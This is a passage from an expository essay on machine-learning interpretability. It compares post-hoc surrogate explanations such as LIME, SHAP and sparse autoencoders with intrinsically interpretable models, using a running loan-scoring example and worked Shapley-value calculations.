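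The neighbouring leaf doesn't always give the smallest change. With one fewer late payment, the applicant would have taken the other branch at the root and might also have got the loan. A bank that uses a tree can list all the changes and let the applicant choose, which avoids Rudin's objection that the bank doesn't know which change is easiest. Izza and colleagues give an algorithm that finds, in polynomial time, every irreducible set of features whose change could reverse the decision.

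Decision lists, which are chains of if-then-else rules, are harder to explain. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the input could reverse a list's prediction, so no known algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every list. The difficulty hardly matters for a list of three rules like the one CORELS found for predicting rearrest, but two supposedly interpretable model families can still differ greatly in how hard they are to explain.

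The last example is a response curve called an individual conditional expectation curve. The bank takes one applicant, varies the income from 10 to 100 thousand while keeping everything else fixed, and plots the model's score at each step. Every plotted point is a real output of the model, even if the model is a neural network. But the curve applies only to that applicant, and it may not show sudden changes between the plotted points.

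How much such a curve reveals depends on the model. In an additive model, the other features contribute a constant $c$ while income varies, so the curve is

$$F(x) = f_1(x_1) + c.$$

For an additive model, the post-hoc income curve has exactly the same shape as the model's own income curve, and that shape is the same for every applicant. In a network with strong interactions, the curve's shape may differ between applicants. The same post-hoc procedure can therefore recover a whole component of an additive model but only a narrow slice of a network. The weaker the network's interactions are, the closer it comes to the additive case.

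### Does source restore the dichotomy?

Sokol and Vogt do keep one distinction between kinds of explanation. They base it on the source of the information, regardless of when or how the explanation is produced. Endogenous explanations come directly from the model and use its own features. Exogenous explanations come from a second model, such as a surrogate, or use a different representation of the data. A rule that a program extracts from the large tree is endogenous, even though the program runs after training. A linear surrogate for the network is exogenous.

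This distinction is partly the old dichotomy with source in place of timing. But it classifies explanations, whereas textbooks use the old dichotomy to divide models into two kinds. The bank could fit a linear surrogate to its own decision tree and get an exogenous explanation of a readable model. It could also plot a response curve for its network without using a second model.

Sokol and Vogt add a second property that comes in degrees, translucency. An explanation is highly translucent if it draws on the model's structure or parameters, and less translucent if it is based only on how outputs respond to inputs. In their summary, ante-hoc interpretability in Rudin's sense means endogenous explanations with high translucency, while post-hoc methods have low translucency or use exogenous information.

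The best reason to treat an explanation's source as a difference in kind is that it seems to provide a guarantee. Sokol and Vogt write that endogenous explanations are guaranteed to be truthful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for training models to be interpretable. It concedes that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argues that they usually can't guarantee success because standard training doesn't tie any explanatory variables to the prediction. A method either has such a guarantee or lacks it, so the difference would be a real dichotomy.

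But some exogenous methods have guarantees too. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) explains an image classifier with a surrogate tree. It divides a picture into segments that are each either visible or covered, so a picture with 11 segments has $2^{11}$, or 2,048, versions. A tree with enough leaves can reproduce the classifier's output for every version, giving it perfect fidelity on these pictures, although a tree with thousands of leaves would be hard to read.

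The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of representation. The researchers covered all but one segment of a photograph of a dog. When they filled the covered segments with their average colours, the network still recognised an Eskimo dog with 77 percent probability. When they used black instead, its top predictions were Siberian husky (59 percent) and chihuahua (17 percent). A surrogate could be exact for either set of pictures, but its explanation could still differ depending on which filling the analyst chose.

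Endogenous explanations can also mislead. The SHAP values for the two single-feature income models were computed from the models' own outputs, yet they did not distinguish one model from the other.

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, describe the source of an explanation as a continuum. It runs from introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, to post-hoc rationalisations, which come from another system or from observing the model as a black box. They observe that any computer program can explain itself introspectively if someone prints the contents of its memory after each instruction. They exclude such useless printouts by requiring the information to keep a symbolic meaning, which depends on who is reading.

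Some explanations of neural networks fall in between, and Sheh and Monteath call these partially introspective. They draw on representations inside the network, but nobody can be sure that they reflect the operations that produced the decision. An explanation can capture more or less of the original computation, even though whether an analyst has fitted a second model is usually a yes-or-no question.

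### Why simple models are readable

If people have to reason about transparent models, we need to know what makes that reasoning easy. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines four types of model that statisticians regard as interpretable. Räz asks only how well a person can grasp the function a trained model computes, not how training produced that function or whether it describes the world correctly.

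Linear models are easy to grasp because a change in a feature has the same effect everywhere. If a late payment lowers one applicant's score by 8 points, it lowers every applicant's score by 8 points, so a person who understands how the model treats one applicant understands how it treats them all. The features' contributions also add up without interacting.

Decision trees have neither property. A tree divides all possible applicants into regions and assigns one value to each. A reader can't infer what happens in one region from what happens in another, and so has to start from the whole division and work down. Trees are still readable because a short sequence of yes-or-no tests describes each region.

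The only functions that both families can represent are constants, such as a score of 50 for everybody. A small tree is generally neither linear nor smooth, and its output can jump up and down as a feature increases. Räz therefore finds no mathematical property that makes both families interpretable and treats them as two separate paradigms.

The other two models extend these paradigms. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, build a function from pieces that stay at zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. A MARS model might compute the bank's score as

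$$60 - 0.5\max(0, d - 25) - 0.4\max(0, d - 25)\max(0, l - 1),$$

where $d$ is the debt ratio in percent and $l$ the number of late payments. Applicants with a ratio of 25 percent or less lose nothing. At 30 percent, an applicant with one late payment loses 2.5 points and an applicant with two loses 4.5. The pieces are the same functions that the hidden units of a common type of neural network compute, but MARS uses few of them and applies them to named features.

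A reader can group the terms of a MARS model by the features they contain and plot the groups that involve one or two features. Additive models can also be plotted in parts. They can use almost any smooth curve for a single feature but include no interactions, whereas MARS can include interactions but keeps each piece simple. MARS also selects the features that matter most, while the standard automatic procedure for additive models fits a curve to every feature.

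### One ordering or several

Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more input features, larger size, more complicated curves for single features, and more complex interactions. If one model is worse than another in some of these respects and better in none, it is reasonable to call the first less interpretable. This settles many comparisons. For example, a linear model is easier to grasp than an additive model with wavy curves for the same features, and a deep neural network does badly in all four respects.

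Other pairs of models have no clear ranking. Suppose the bank records 100 features. A linear model that uses all of them has 100 weights and no interactions, while a tree with three tests is much smaller but makes its features interact. MARS and additive models can't be clearly ranked either, because MARS has more complex interactions and additive models have more complicated curves. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks only some pairs a partial order.

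Ranking every pair requires deciding how much one kind of complexity counts against another. For example, when MARS prunes a model, it penalises both the number of terms and the number of thresholds. Users choose the balance between the two penalties for practical reasons, and Räz finds no theoretical justification for it. Attempts to define interpretable models by a cutoff have the same problem, because a cutoff requires a single scale.

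*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also places models on more than one dimension, separating how well people can identify what a model's components do from how well they can relate the model to knowledge of its field. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, scores low on the first because its workings are very hard to interpret, and higher on the second because its predictions fit biochemical principles.

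Räz regards this variety as harmless and compares it to mathematical proof. Different theorems need different methods of proof, but mathematicians can still check whether a given proof works. Similarly, a person can say exactly what they understand about a linear model or a small tree without deciding which of the two is more interpretable.

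## Do explanation methods differ only in how much engineering goes into the surrogate?

Räz found no common scale for readable models. A bolder view ranks all explanations, including readable models, on a single scale of how much engineering went into a surrogate. No single author seems to have made the whole argument, but it is easy to reconstruct from claims that several have made.

### The argument from engineering

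*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, treats any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly describes post-hoc methods as relying on a helper model, which either mimics the whole original model or captures one aspect of it, such as how much each input contributes. The survey calls both types surrogates because they are often hard to tell apart.

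Someone has to decide which features a surrogate uses, which inputs it covers, what form it takes and what counts as an error. A bank that accepts a software package's default settings will probably get a rough surrogate. A research team that works on these decisions for a year may get one that follows the network closely, and if the team could go on indefinitely, the surrogate and the network would no longer differ. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful "unless it is the complete description of the model itself". An intrinsically interpretable model is then one whose designers did all this work beforehand, so it serves as its own surrogate.

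Some methods on opposite sides of the supposed divide look similar. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) compares LIME with contextual explanation networks, which build a similar mechanism into a neural network. LIME fits a linear approximation after the network has made its prediction, whereas a contextual explanation network learns to predict and explain together. Both give the reader a simple local model, so the second could be seen as only moving the engineering to an earlier stage.

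### The design choices in LIME

Even a simple surrogate involves a lot of choices. To explain what a model $f$ does with a case $x$, LIME picks from a class of candidates $G$ the surrogate

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, $\pi_x$ determines which cases count as near, and $\Omega(g)$ measures how complex $g$ is.

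The designer first chooses the features the surrogate will use. In LIME, these can differ from the model's own inputs, which may be unreadable. For text, the surrogate uses the presence or absence of each word, and for images, the presence or absence of patches of similar pixels, so every case becomes a list of ones and zeros. This limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain this model, because the tone covers the entire picture.

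LIME then creates a small dataset by switching off random sets of features and running the model on each altered case. For a loan application, switching off a feature could mean replacing it with the value of a typical applicant. For an applicant with two late payments and a high debt ratio, the network's risk score might be 90, falling to 40 without the late payments, 50 without the high debt ratio and 30 without either. The late payments would then add 50 points when the debt ratio is high but only 20 when it is normal.

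A linear surrogate has to give the late payments a single weight, and the result depends on how much each altered case counts. LIME uses

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z$ is an altered case, $z'$ its list of ones and zeros, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. If $\sigma$ is so large that all four cases count equally, a linear surrogate with a constant term gives 35 points to the late payments and 25 to the debt ratio. If $\sigma$ is so small that the case with both features switched off hardly matters, the weights become 50 and 40. The network is the same in both explanations.

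The last two choices are the class of surrogates and the penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models with at most $K$ non-zero weights, so $\Omega(g)$ is zero up to that limit and infinite beyond it. They select the $K$ features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights by least squares. With $K = 1$, the explanation the bank receives would include only the late payments. For a decision tree, $\Omega$ could be the depth.

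Sampling also adds some randomness. An application with 30 switchable features has about a billion altered versions, and LIME typically samples a few thousand. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to this noise because it gives distant samples little weight, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

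A rough surrogate can still be valuable, because even a short list of words can show that nobody should rely on a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. The explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class.

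### Eight methods in one formula

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that LIME and seven other attribution methods solve versions of the same problem:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

The case to explain is $x_0$, $\xi$ is a random alteration of it, and the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ defines the neighbourhood. All eight methods use linear surrogates but differ in $\mathcal{Z}$ and in the loss $\ell$.

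This is surprising for methods based on gradients, because nobody fits a model when computing a gradient. The connection is a loss that compares slopes instead of outputs. With one feature and a surrogate of slope $w$, the problem is to minimise the average of $(f'(x_0+\xi) - w)^2$. The number with the smallest average squared distance from a varying quantity is its mean, so

$$w = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,[f'(x_0 + \xi)].$$

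SmoothGrad computes exactly this, the average gradient over noisy copies of the input. As the noise shrinks to zero, the average becomes the plain gradient.

| Method | How the input varies | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Random noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise added | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
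| Gradient × Input | All features scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, nearby cases weighted more | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, weights taken from Shapley values | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

In the loan example, KernelSHAP gives the late payments 35 points, while occlusion, which compares the score with and without one feature, gives them 50. Critics of post-hoc methods complain about this kind of disagreement, and Han and colleagues trace it to the different neighbourhoods and losses the methods use.

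They also define precisely the limit at which the surrogate becomes the model. If the model already belongs to the class $G$, a good method should return the model itself for some setting of the noise, a property they call model recovery. Many popular methods lack this property. Suppose a linear score drops by 8 points for every late payment. The plain gradient returns −8, but for an applicant with two late payments, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return −16, the weight multiplied by the feature's value. That is a sensible measure of the total points this applicant lost, but a reader who took it for the effect of each late payment would be wrong by a factor of two.

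Han and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a linear regression for life expectancy, trained on 2,938 records from the World Health Organization, and found similar results for a logistic regression on 9,871 credit applications from FICO. They can repair Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input by changing the loss slightly, but methods that switch features off remain unreliable for continuous data even then. For example, if a score rises and falls with income but is the same at zero as at the applicant's income, setting income to zero doesn't change the score, and the surrogate doesn't capture the variation in between.

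For models outside $G$, they prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let

$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any model in $G$ can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least $d(f,G)$. The proof is short. Since no model in $G$ has a worst-case error below $d(f,G)$, the chosen surrogate must be at least that wrong somewhere, and some neighbourhood contains that place.

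The theorem weakens the argument from engineering because the distance $d(f,G)$ depends only on the model and the class of surrogates. Better sampling, weighting and loss functions cannot reduce it. To get closer than this to the network everywhere, a team has to allow surrogates outside the original class. If that class already contained everything readers could follow, the explanation becomes harder to read.

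*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a single local explanation allows no conclusions about a model unless the developer can assert that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. An applicant who learns that the slope for income is positive at 40 thousand knows nothing about the slope at 41 thousand, because it could change sign in between. The explanation has to come with extra information. LIME can supply some of it, because users can measure and report how well the surrogate fits its samples, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out.

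The formula doesn't show that every explanation is a surrogate. It covers only methods that score features, and several popular ones for images, including Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, don't fit. It also doesn't rank the eight methods by effort. Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while LIME runs the model thousands of times, yet it is the gradient that recovers a linear model. When Han and colleagues tested explanations of a neural network by switching features off, LIME and the other methods in its group did best, but when they added noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The methods measure different things, and none is a more developed version of another.

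### Queries, surrogates and errors

A position paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), makes the choice of question explicit. It describes an interpretability task by a distribution of queries $\mu$, a class of permitted surrogates $\mathcal{E}$ and a measure of error $D$. The quality of a surrogate $e$ is its expected error

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big],$$

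where $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ the true answer to a query and $S_e(q)$ the surrogate's answer.

Queries can concern a network's internals as well as its outputs, so the scheme also covers methods that examine them. For example, an analyst may ask what the network would do if a hidden unit were set to a given value, and then check the answer by setting it. A probe is a small classifier used to predict a property, such as whether a film review is positive, from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute). In circuit discovery, the surrogate is a small part of the network that should behave like the whole when researchers disable the rest.

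The network with 20,002 hidden units that computed a simple linear score shows how the queries matter. The linear formula has no error if $\mu$ contains only questions about outputs. But if $\mu$ also contains questions about what happens when someone changes a hidden unit, analysts can't answer those from the formula. When a decision tree makes the bank's decisions, they can answer every such question about it from the tree itself. So part of what seemed to be a difference in source is a difference in the range of questions an explanation can be used to answer, and analysts can extend that range one question at a time.

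Some tasks have more than one best answer. For example, a network might have two internal units, A and B, that both copy a warning sign from the input, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A predicts every output correctly, and so does a circuit with only B. The two are equally small, so preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them. But if an analyst forces A to 1 when the warning sign is absent, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Once $\mu$ includes interventions on both units, only the circuit with both has zero error.

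In this framework, a network has no single correct explanation, but once someone fixes the queries, the class and the error, which surrogates are best is an objective matter. An analyst can still choose a task that favours a particular explanation, and under the paper's proposal need only report that choice. The paper also excludes studies of what people understand, so it can't show whether the best surrogate is readable.

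### Surrogates for a network's internals

The most heavily engineered surrogates describe what happens inside large neural networks. Recall the network that turned the text of each application into 300 numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list of activations $a$ in terms of many fixed directions $d_j$:

$$a \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j(a)\, d_j.$$

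There are usually far more than 300 directions, but for any one application nearly all the coefficients $h_j(a)$ are zero. If training goes well, some directions correspond to things people recognise, such as a mention of a previous bankruptcy. The training objective resembles LIME's, with one term for accurate reconstruction and another that keeps the number of active directions small.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that the network represents features as directions and uses only a few at a time. Two popular variants, TopK and JumpReLU, discard weak coefficients and so also assume that weakly active features are rarely important. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because many different sets of directions can describe the same activations. Extra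 engineering can therefore add the designer's assumptions to an explanation as well as make it match the network more closely.

To build a replacement model, researchers train readable components of this kind to approximate some of the network's layers, then substitute them for those layers. When they run the resulting model, they can trace a prediction from one component to the next. The components are imperfect, so the model's outputs may differ from the original network's. Researchers can correct this for a particular input by adding the difference back as an error term. The replacement then has perfect fidelity for that input, but nobody can read the error term, so the correction doesn't explain anything more.

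### Is mechanistic interpretability a third kind?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, and sparse autoencoders are among their main tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count it as a third variety of interpretability, separate from interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. They describe post-hoc methods as a search for explanations that correlate with a model's behaviour but may be just-so stories, and mechanistic interpretability as a search for structure that the network acquired in training and that exists whether or not anyone finds it.

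To state the goal, they distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is fidelity, from explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness, a strict form of mechanistic faithfulness, is the extent to which an explanation's intermediate results match the network's activations at every layer. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that exist in the network, gives a causal chain without gaps, and is open to refutation.

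Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe there is something to find because of an argument from the philosophy of science. If scientific theories were nowhere near the truth, their success in predicting new observations would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument first to networks, which predict new cases so well that their internal structure probably reflects the world. They then apply it to explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, even when researchers intervene, it would be an odd coincidence for the explanation to be wrong.

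The second application is less secure than the first, because success is good evidence only if few rival explanations would also have succeeded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that with most current methods, many would. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that in the example with units A and B, the true account includes both units, and interventions reveal it. That seems right, but the analyst in this small example knew where to intervene. In a large network with many redundant pathways, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations.

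Whether this counts as a third kind depends on the test. A sparse autoencoder is post-hoc in that it is trained after the network, and it is a second model, like a surrogate tree. Explanatory faithfulness comes in degrees, since its definition includes the words "to the extent that", and a circuit may match the network well in some layers and badly in others. Mechanistic work differs mainly in its standard of success. A linear surrogate that gets all the outputs right by steps the network never takes is enough for someone who only wants to predict the outputs, but it fails as a mechanistic explanation.

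### Effort, complexity and fidelity

Engineering effort does not provide a single scale, because more effort does not steadily bring a surrogate closer to the model. Anyone can get a perfectly faithful explanation with no design work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "straightforward explanation" is a record of every operation that the network carries out on an input. It formally proves that the network gives this output for this input, but it is as useless to a reader as the memory printouts that Sheh and Monteath exclude. A useful explanation takes effort because the designer has to leave things out.

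Complexity can change without extra effort too. A bank that raises LIME's limit from five features to fifty changes one setting and gets explanations ten times as long. If the model is nearly linear in five features and ignores the rest, the longer explanations will be hardly any more faithful.

Effort also varies greatly among intrinsically interpretable models. A linear model takes little effort to design, but Rudin admits that a short, accurate list of rules can take a great deal. Mumuni and Mumuni note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that some networks become readable only through explicit interventions in their design, and they hesitate to call such networks inherently interpretable. If effort determined how interpretable a model is, a linear regression would be at the opposite end of the scale from these networks, and a sparse autoencoder that took months to build would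 count as closer to intrinsic interpretability than the regression.

If the bank replaced the network with its surrogate tree tomorrow, the tree would become an intrinsically interpretable model without any further engineering. The switch would matter to applicants who challenge a decision. According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation "constructed by a different system, using different logic". If an applicant shows today that one of the tree's tests is unreasonable, the bank can answer that the network may not use that test, but it couldn't give that answer if the tree made the decisions.

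*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* also claims that approximating a complex function with a simpler one unavoidably produces explanations that change abruptly between similar cases. That goes too far, because a global surrogate that the bank fits once gives every applicant the same formula, however complex the network is. But the network would still determine the bank's decisions, no matter how much the formula improved.

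### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

More engineering also brings a risk of finding spurious patterns, which the argument leaves out. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Activity in some parts of the fish's brain seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. With so many places to test, some will match by chance, and the standard procedure did not correct for this.

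*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for explanations of networks. Researchers take the same architecture, replace its trained weights with random ones and apply the same method again. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score of the explanation for the trained network, and they repeat the procedure on $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

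With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01, which occurs when none of them scores as high as the trained one.

The first experiment used 1,000 film reviews and BERT, a language model. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Random layers scramble the words of a review but do not erase them, so a probe can still pick up traces of "terrible" or "wonderful". The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. The result doesn't show that BERT failed to learn this either, since its advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers, and a larger test might have confirmed that advantage.

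The second experiment used probes to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies significantly, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. The third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, another language model. Here the random versions kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. Probes on these embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and probes on the output of all the random layers still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, so Pythia does seem to learn something about geography beyond what its embeddings contain. But a researcher who compared the probes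 only with guessing would have credited the layers with a lot of information that was already in the embeddings.

A linear probe is one of the least engineered surrogates, so these numbers alone don't show that extra design makes matters worse. But it can, and the probe's parameter count suggests why. BERT describes each review with 768 numbers, so a linear probe has 769 adjustable parameters. With only 300 reviews, it could almost always reproduce any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. The researchers tested the probe on reviews it had not seen to expose this error, but flexible surrogates can succeed spuriously in other ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Heap and colleagues, who found seemingly interpretable features when they trained sparse autoencoders on random networks. It also cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that methods for matching a network to a high-level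 algorithm can, in general, find a match even in a random network.

Restricting the class of surrogates reduces this danger but may exclude the true explanation. A team that tries several architectures, penalties and ways of labelling features, and keeps the version that looks best, has in effect searched a larger class than the one it reports. For a fair comparison, it would have to run the same search on the random networks.

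## Can a post-hoc explanation be extended step by step into an interpretable model?

Approximating a network more closely than the best linear surrogate does requires a richer class of surrogates. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) extend SHAP explanations step by step. They start with one number per feature, add interactions between two features, then three, and end with an additive model that equals the original function.

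### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP in 1953. In SHAP, the players are features and the payoff is the prediction. The rule needs a value $v(S)$ for every set $S$ of features, which stands for the model's output when only those features are known. One way to get it is to fix the features in $S$ at the applicant's values and average the output over the values that the other features take in the data. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

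$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The term in brackets is what feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$, and the weights average this over all the orders in which features could join. By completeness, the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

Take two independent features that each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the function

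$$f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 4x_1x_2.$$

The average output is 0. It is $x_1$ if only $x_1$ is known and $2x_2$ if only $x_2$ is known. At the point (1, 1), the output is 7. Knowing $x_1$ raises the average output by 1 if $x_2$ is unknown and by 7 − 2 = 5 if $x_2$ is already known, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of the two, 3. For $x_2$ the increases are 2 and 6, so its Shapley value is 4.

The additive model $g = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ has the same output and the same Shapley values as $f$ at this point, so we can't determine from the values 3 and 4 which function they describe. At (1, −1), the values are 3 and −4 for $g$, but −1 and −4 for $f$. Under $f$, the contribution of $x_1$ has changed sign although $x_1$ has not changed.

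### Main effects and interactions

The sign changes because a Shapley value mixes what a feature does alone with what it does in combination. Bordt and von Luxburg separate these by writing the function as a sum of terms, one for each set of features:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S), \qquad f_S(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

The term for the empty set is the average output, the terms for single features are main effects, and the rest are interactions. An interaction is what remains after subtracting the terms for all smaller sets. For the pair in the example, the interaction is 7 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 4.

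A function can be split up in many other ways. For instance, we could put all of $f$ into the pair term and set both main effects to zero. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each suitable $v$ corresponds to exactly one decomposition, so the choice of $v$ determines the split.

Shapley values divide every interaction equally among the features involved:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

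At (1, 1), $x_1$ gets its main effect of 1 and half the interaction of 4, for a total of 3. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses such shares to compare explanation methods. Its scheme explains why KernelSHAP gave the loan applicant's late payments 35 points and occlusion gave them 50. The late payments have a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 30 with the high debt ratio. KernelSHAP counts half of that interaction, while occlusion counts all of it.

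Equal sharing can also give an influential feature a Shapley value of zero. If the interaction in the example were $-2x_1x_2$, the Shapley value of $x_1$ at (1, 1) would be 1 − 1 = 0, yet changing $x_1$ to −1 would raise the output from 1 to 3.

### n-Shapley values

An explanation of order $n$ assigns a number to every group of up to $n$ features. To build one, Bordt and von Luxburg use an older index that gives a group its own term plus a share of every larger interaction that contains it:

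$$\Delta_S = \sum_{K \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus S} \frac{f_{S \cup K}}{1+|K|}.$$

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. The n-Shapley values start from there at order 1 and continue by the rule

$$\Phi^n_S = \begin{cases} \Delta_S & \text{if } |S| = n,\\[4pt] \Phi^{n-1}_S + B_{n-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{|K| = n-|S|} \Delta_{S \cup K} & \text{if } |S| < n, \end{cases}$$

where $K$ again contains only features outside $S$. The Bernoulli numbers $B_1 = -\tfrac12$, $B_2 = \tfrac16$, $B_3 = 0$ and so on correct for double counting, so that the total stays the same at every order.

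In the example, order 2 assigns 4 to the pair and subtracts 2 from each feature's contribution. At (1, 1), the contributions for $f$ are 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and 4 for the pair. For $g$ they are 3, 4 and 0, so order 2 distinguishes the two functions. At (1, −1), the contributions for $f$ are 1, −2 and −4, so $x_1$ contributes the same amount as at (1, 1).

If the order is too low, the explanation still assigns the leftover interactions to the wrong terms. An example with a third feature of the same kind is the function $6x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). Order 1 gives each feature 2. Order 2 gives each pair 3 and each feature −1, which adds up to 6, but the function has no main effects or pairwise interactions. Only order 3 correctly assigns 6 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

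### When the explanation recovers the model

Bordt and von Luxburg's main theorem concerns models that are already additive, with interactions among at most $n$ features. For such a model, the n-Shapley values of order $n$ equal the terms $f_S$ of its decomposition. Two other indices, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap, give the same values, because they differ from n-Shapley values only in how they distribute interactions among more than $n$ features, and these models have no such interactions.

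The theorem requires one of two ways of treating absent features. Interventional SHAP averages over them regardless of the known features' values, and the theorem then holds however strongly the features depend on each other. Observational SHAP averages only over cases that share the known values, and the theorem then holds only if the features are independent.

The reason is that interventional averaging never creates new interactions, because fixing a feature can't affect a term that doesn't use it. Observational averaging can create them, because a known feature carries information about the absent ones. Bordt and von Luxburg illustrate this with the function $x_1 + x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If their correlation is 0.5, the observational Shapley value of $x_1$ is $1.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$. This is 1 at (1, 1) but 1.5 at (1, −1), although the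 function is just a sum. The interventional value is 1 at both points.

Interventional averaging has its own drawback, because it runs the model on combinations of features that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The model's behavior on these combinations may be largely irrelevant to any real decision.

At order 1, the theorem implies that ordinary interventional SHAP values recover every additive model without interactions, even if its curves bend or jump. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this with an additive model that predicts from Californian census data whether someone's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. They used KernelSHAP to approximate the SHAP values for people in the test set and plotted the values for the place-of-work feature. The points lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

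For one applicant, however, the explanation gives only one point on each curve, so SHAP could not distinguish the two income models whose scores were equal at 40 thousand but moved in opposite directions as income rose. An analyst who computed SHAP values for applicants with many different incomes would recover both curves and see which one rises.

### How the number of terms grows

An explanation of order $n$ for $d$ features can contain

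$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{d}{k}$$

terms, not counting the constant. For a fixed order, this grows roughly like $d^n$, and at full order it reaches $2^d - 1$.

| Features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 385 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,525 | 31,930 | about 1 billion |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about 4 million | about 10³⁰ |

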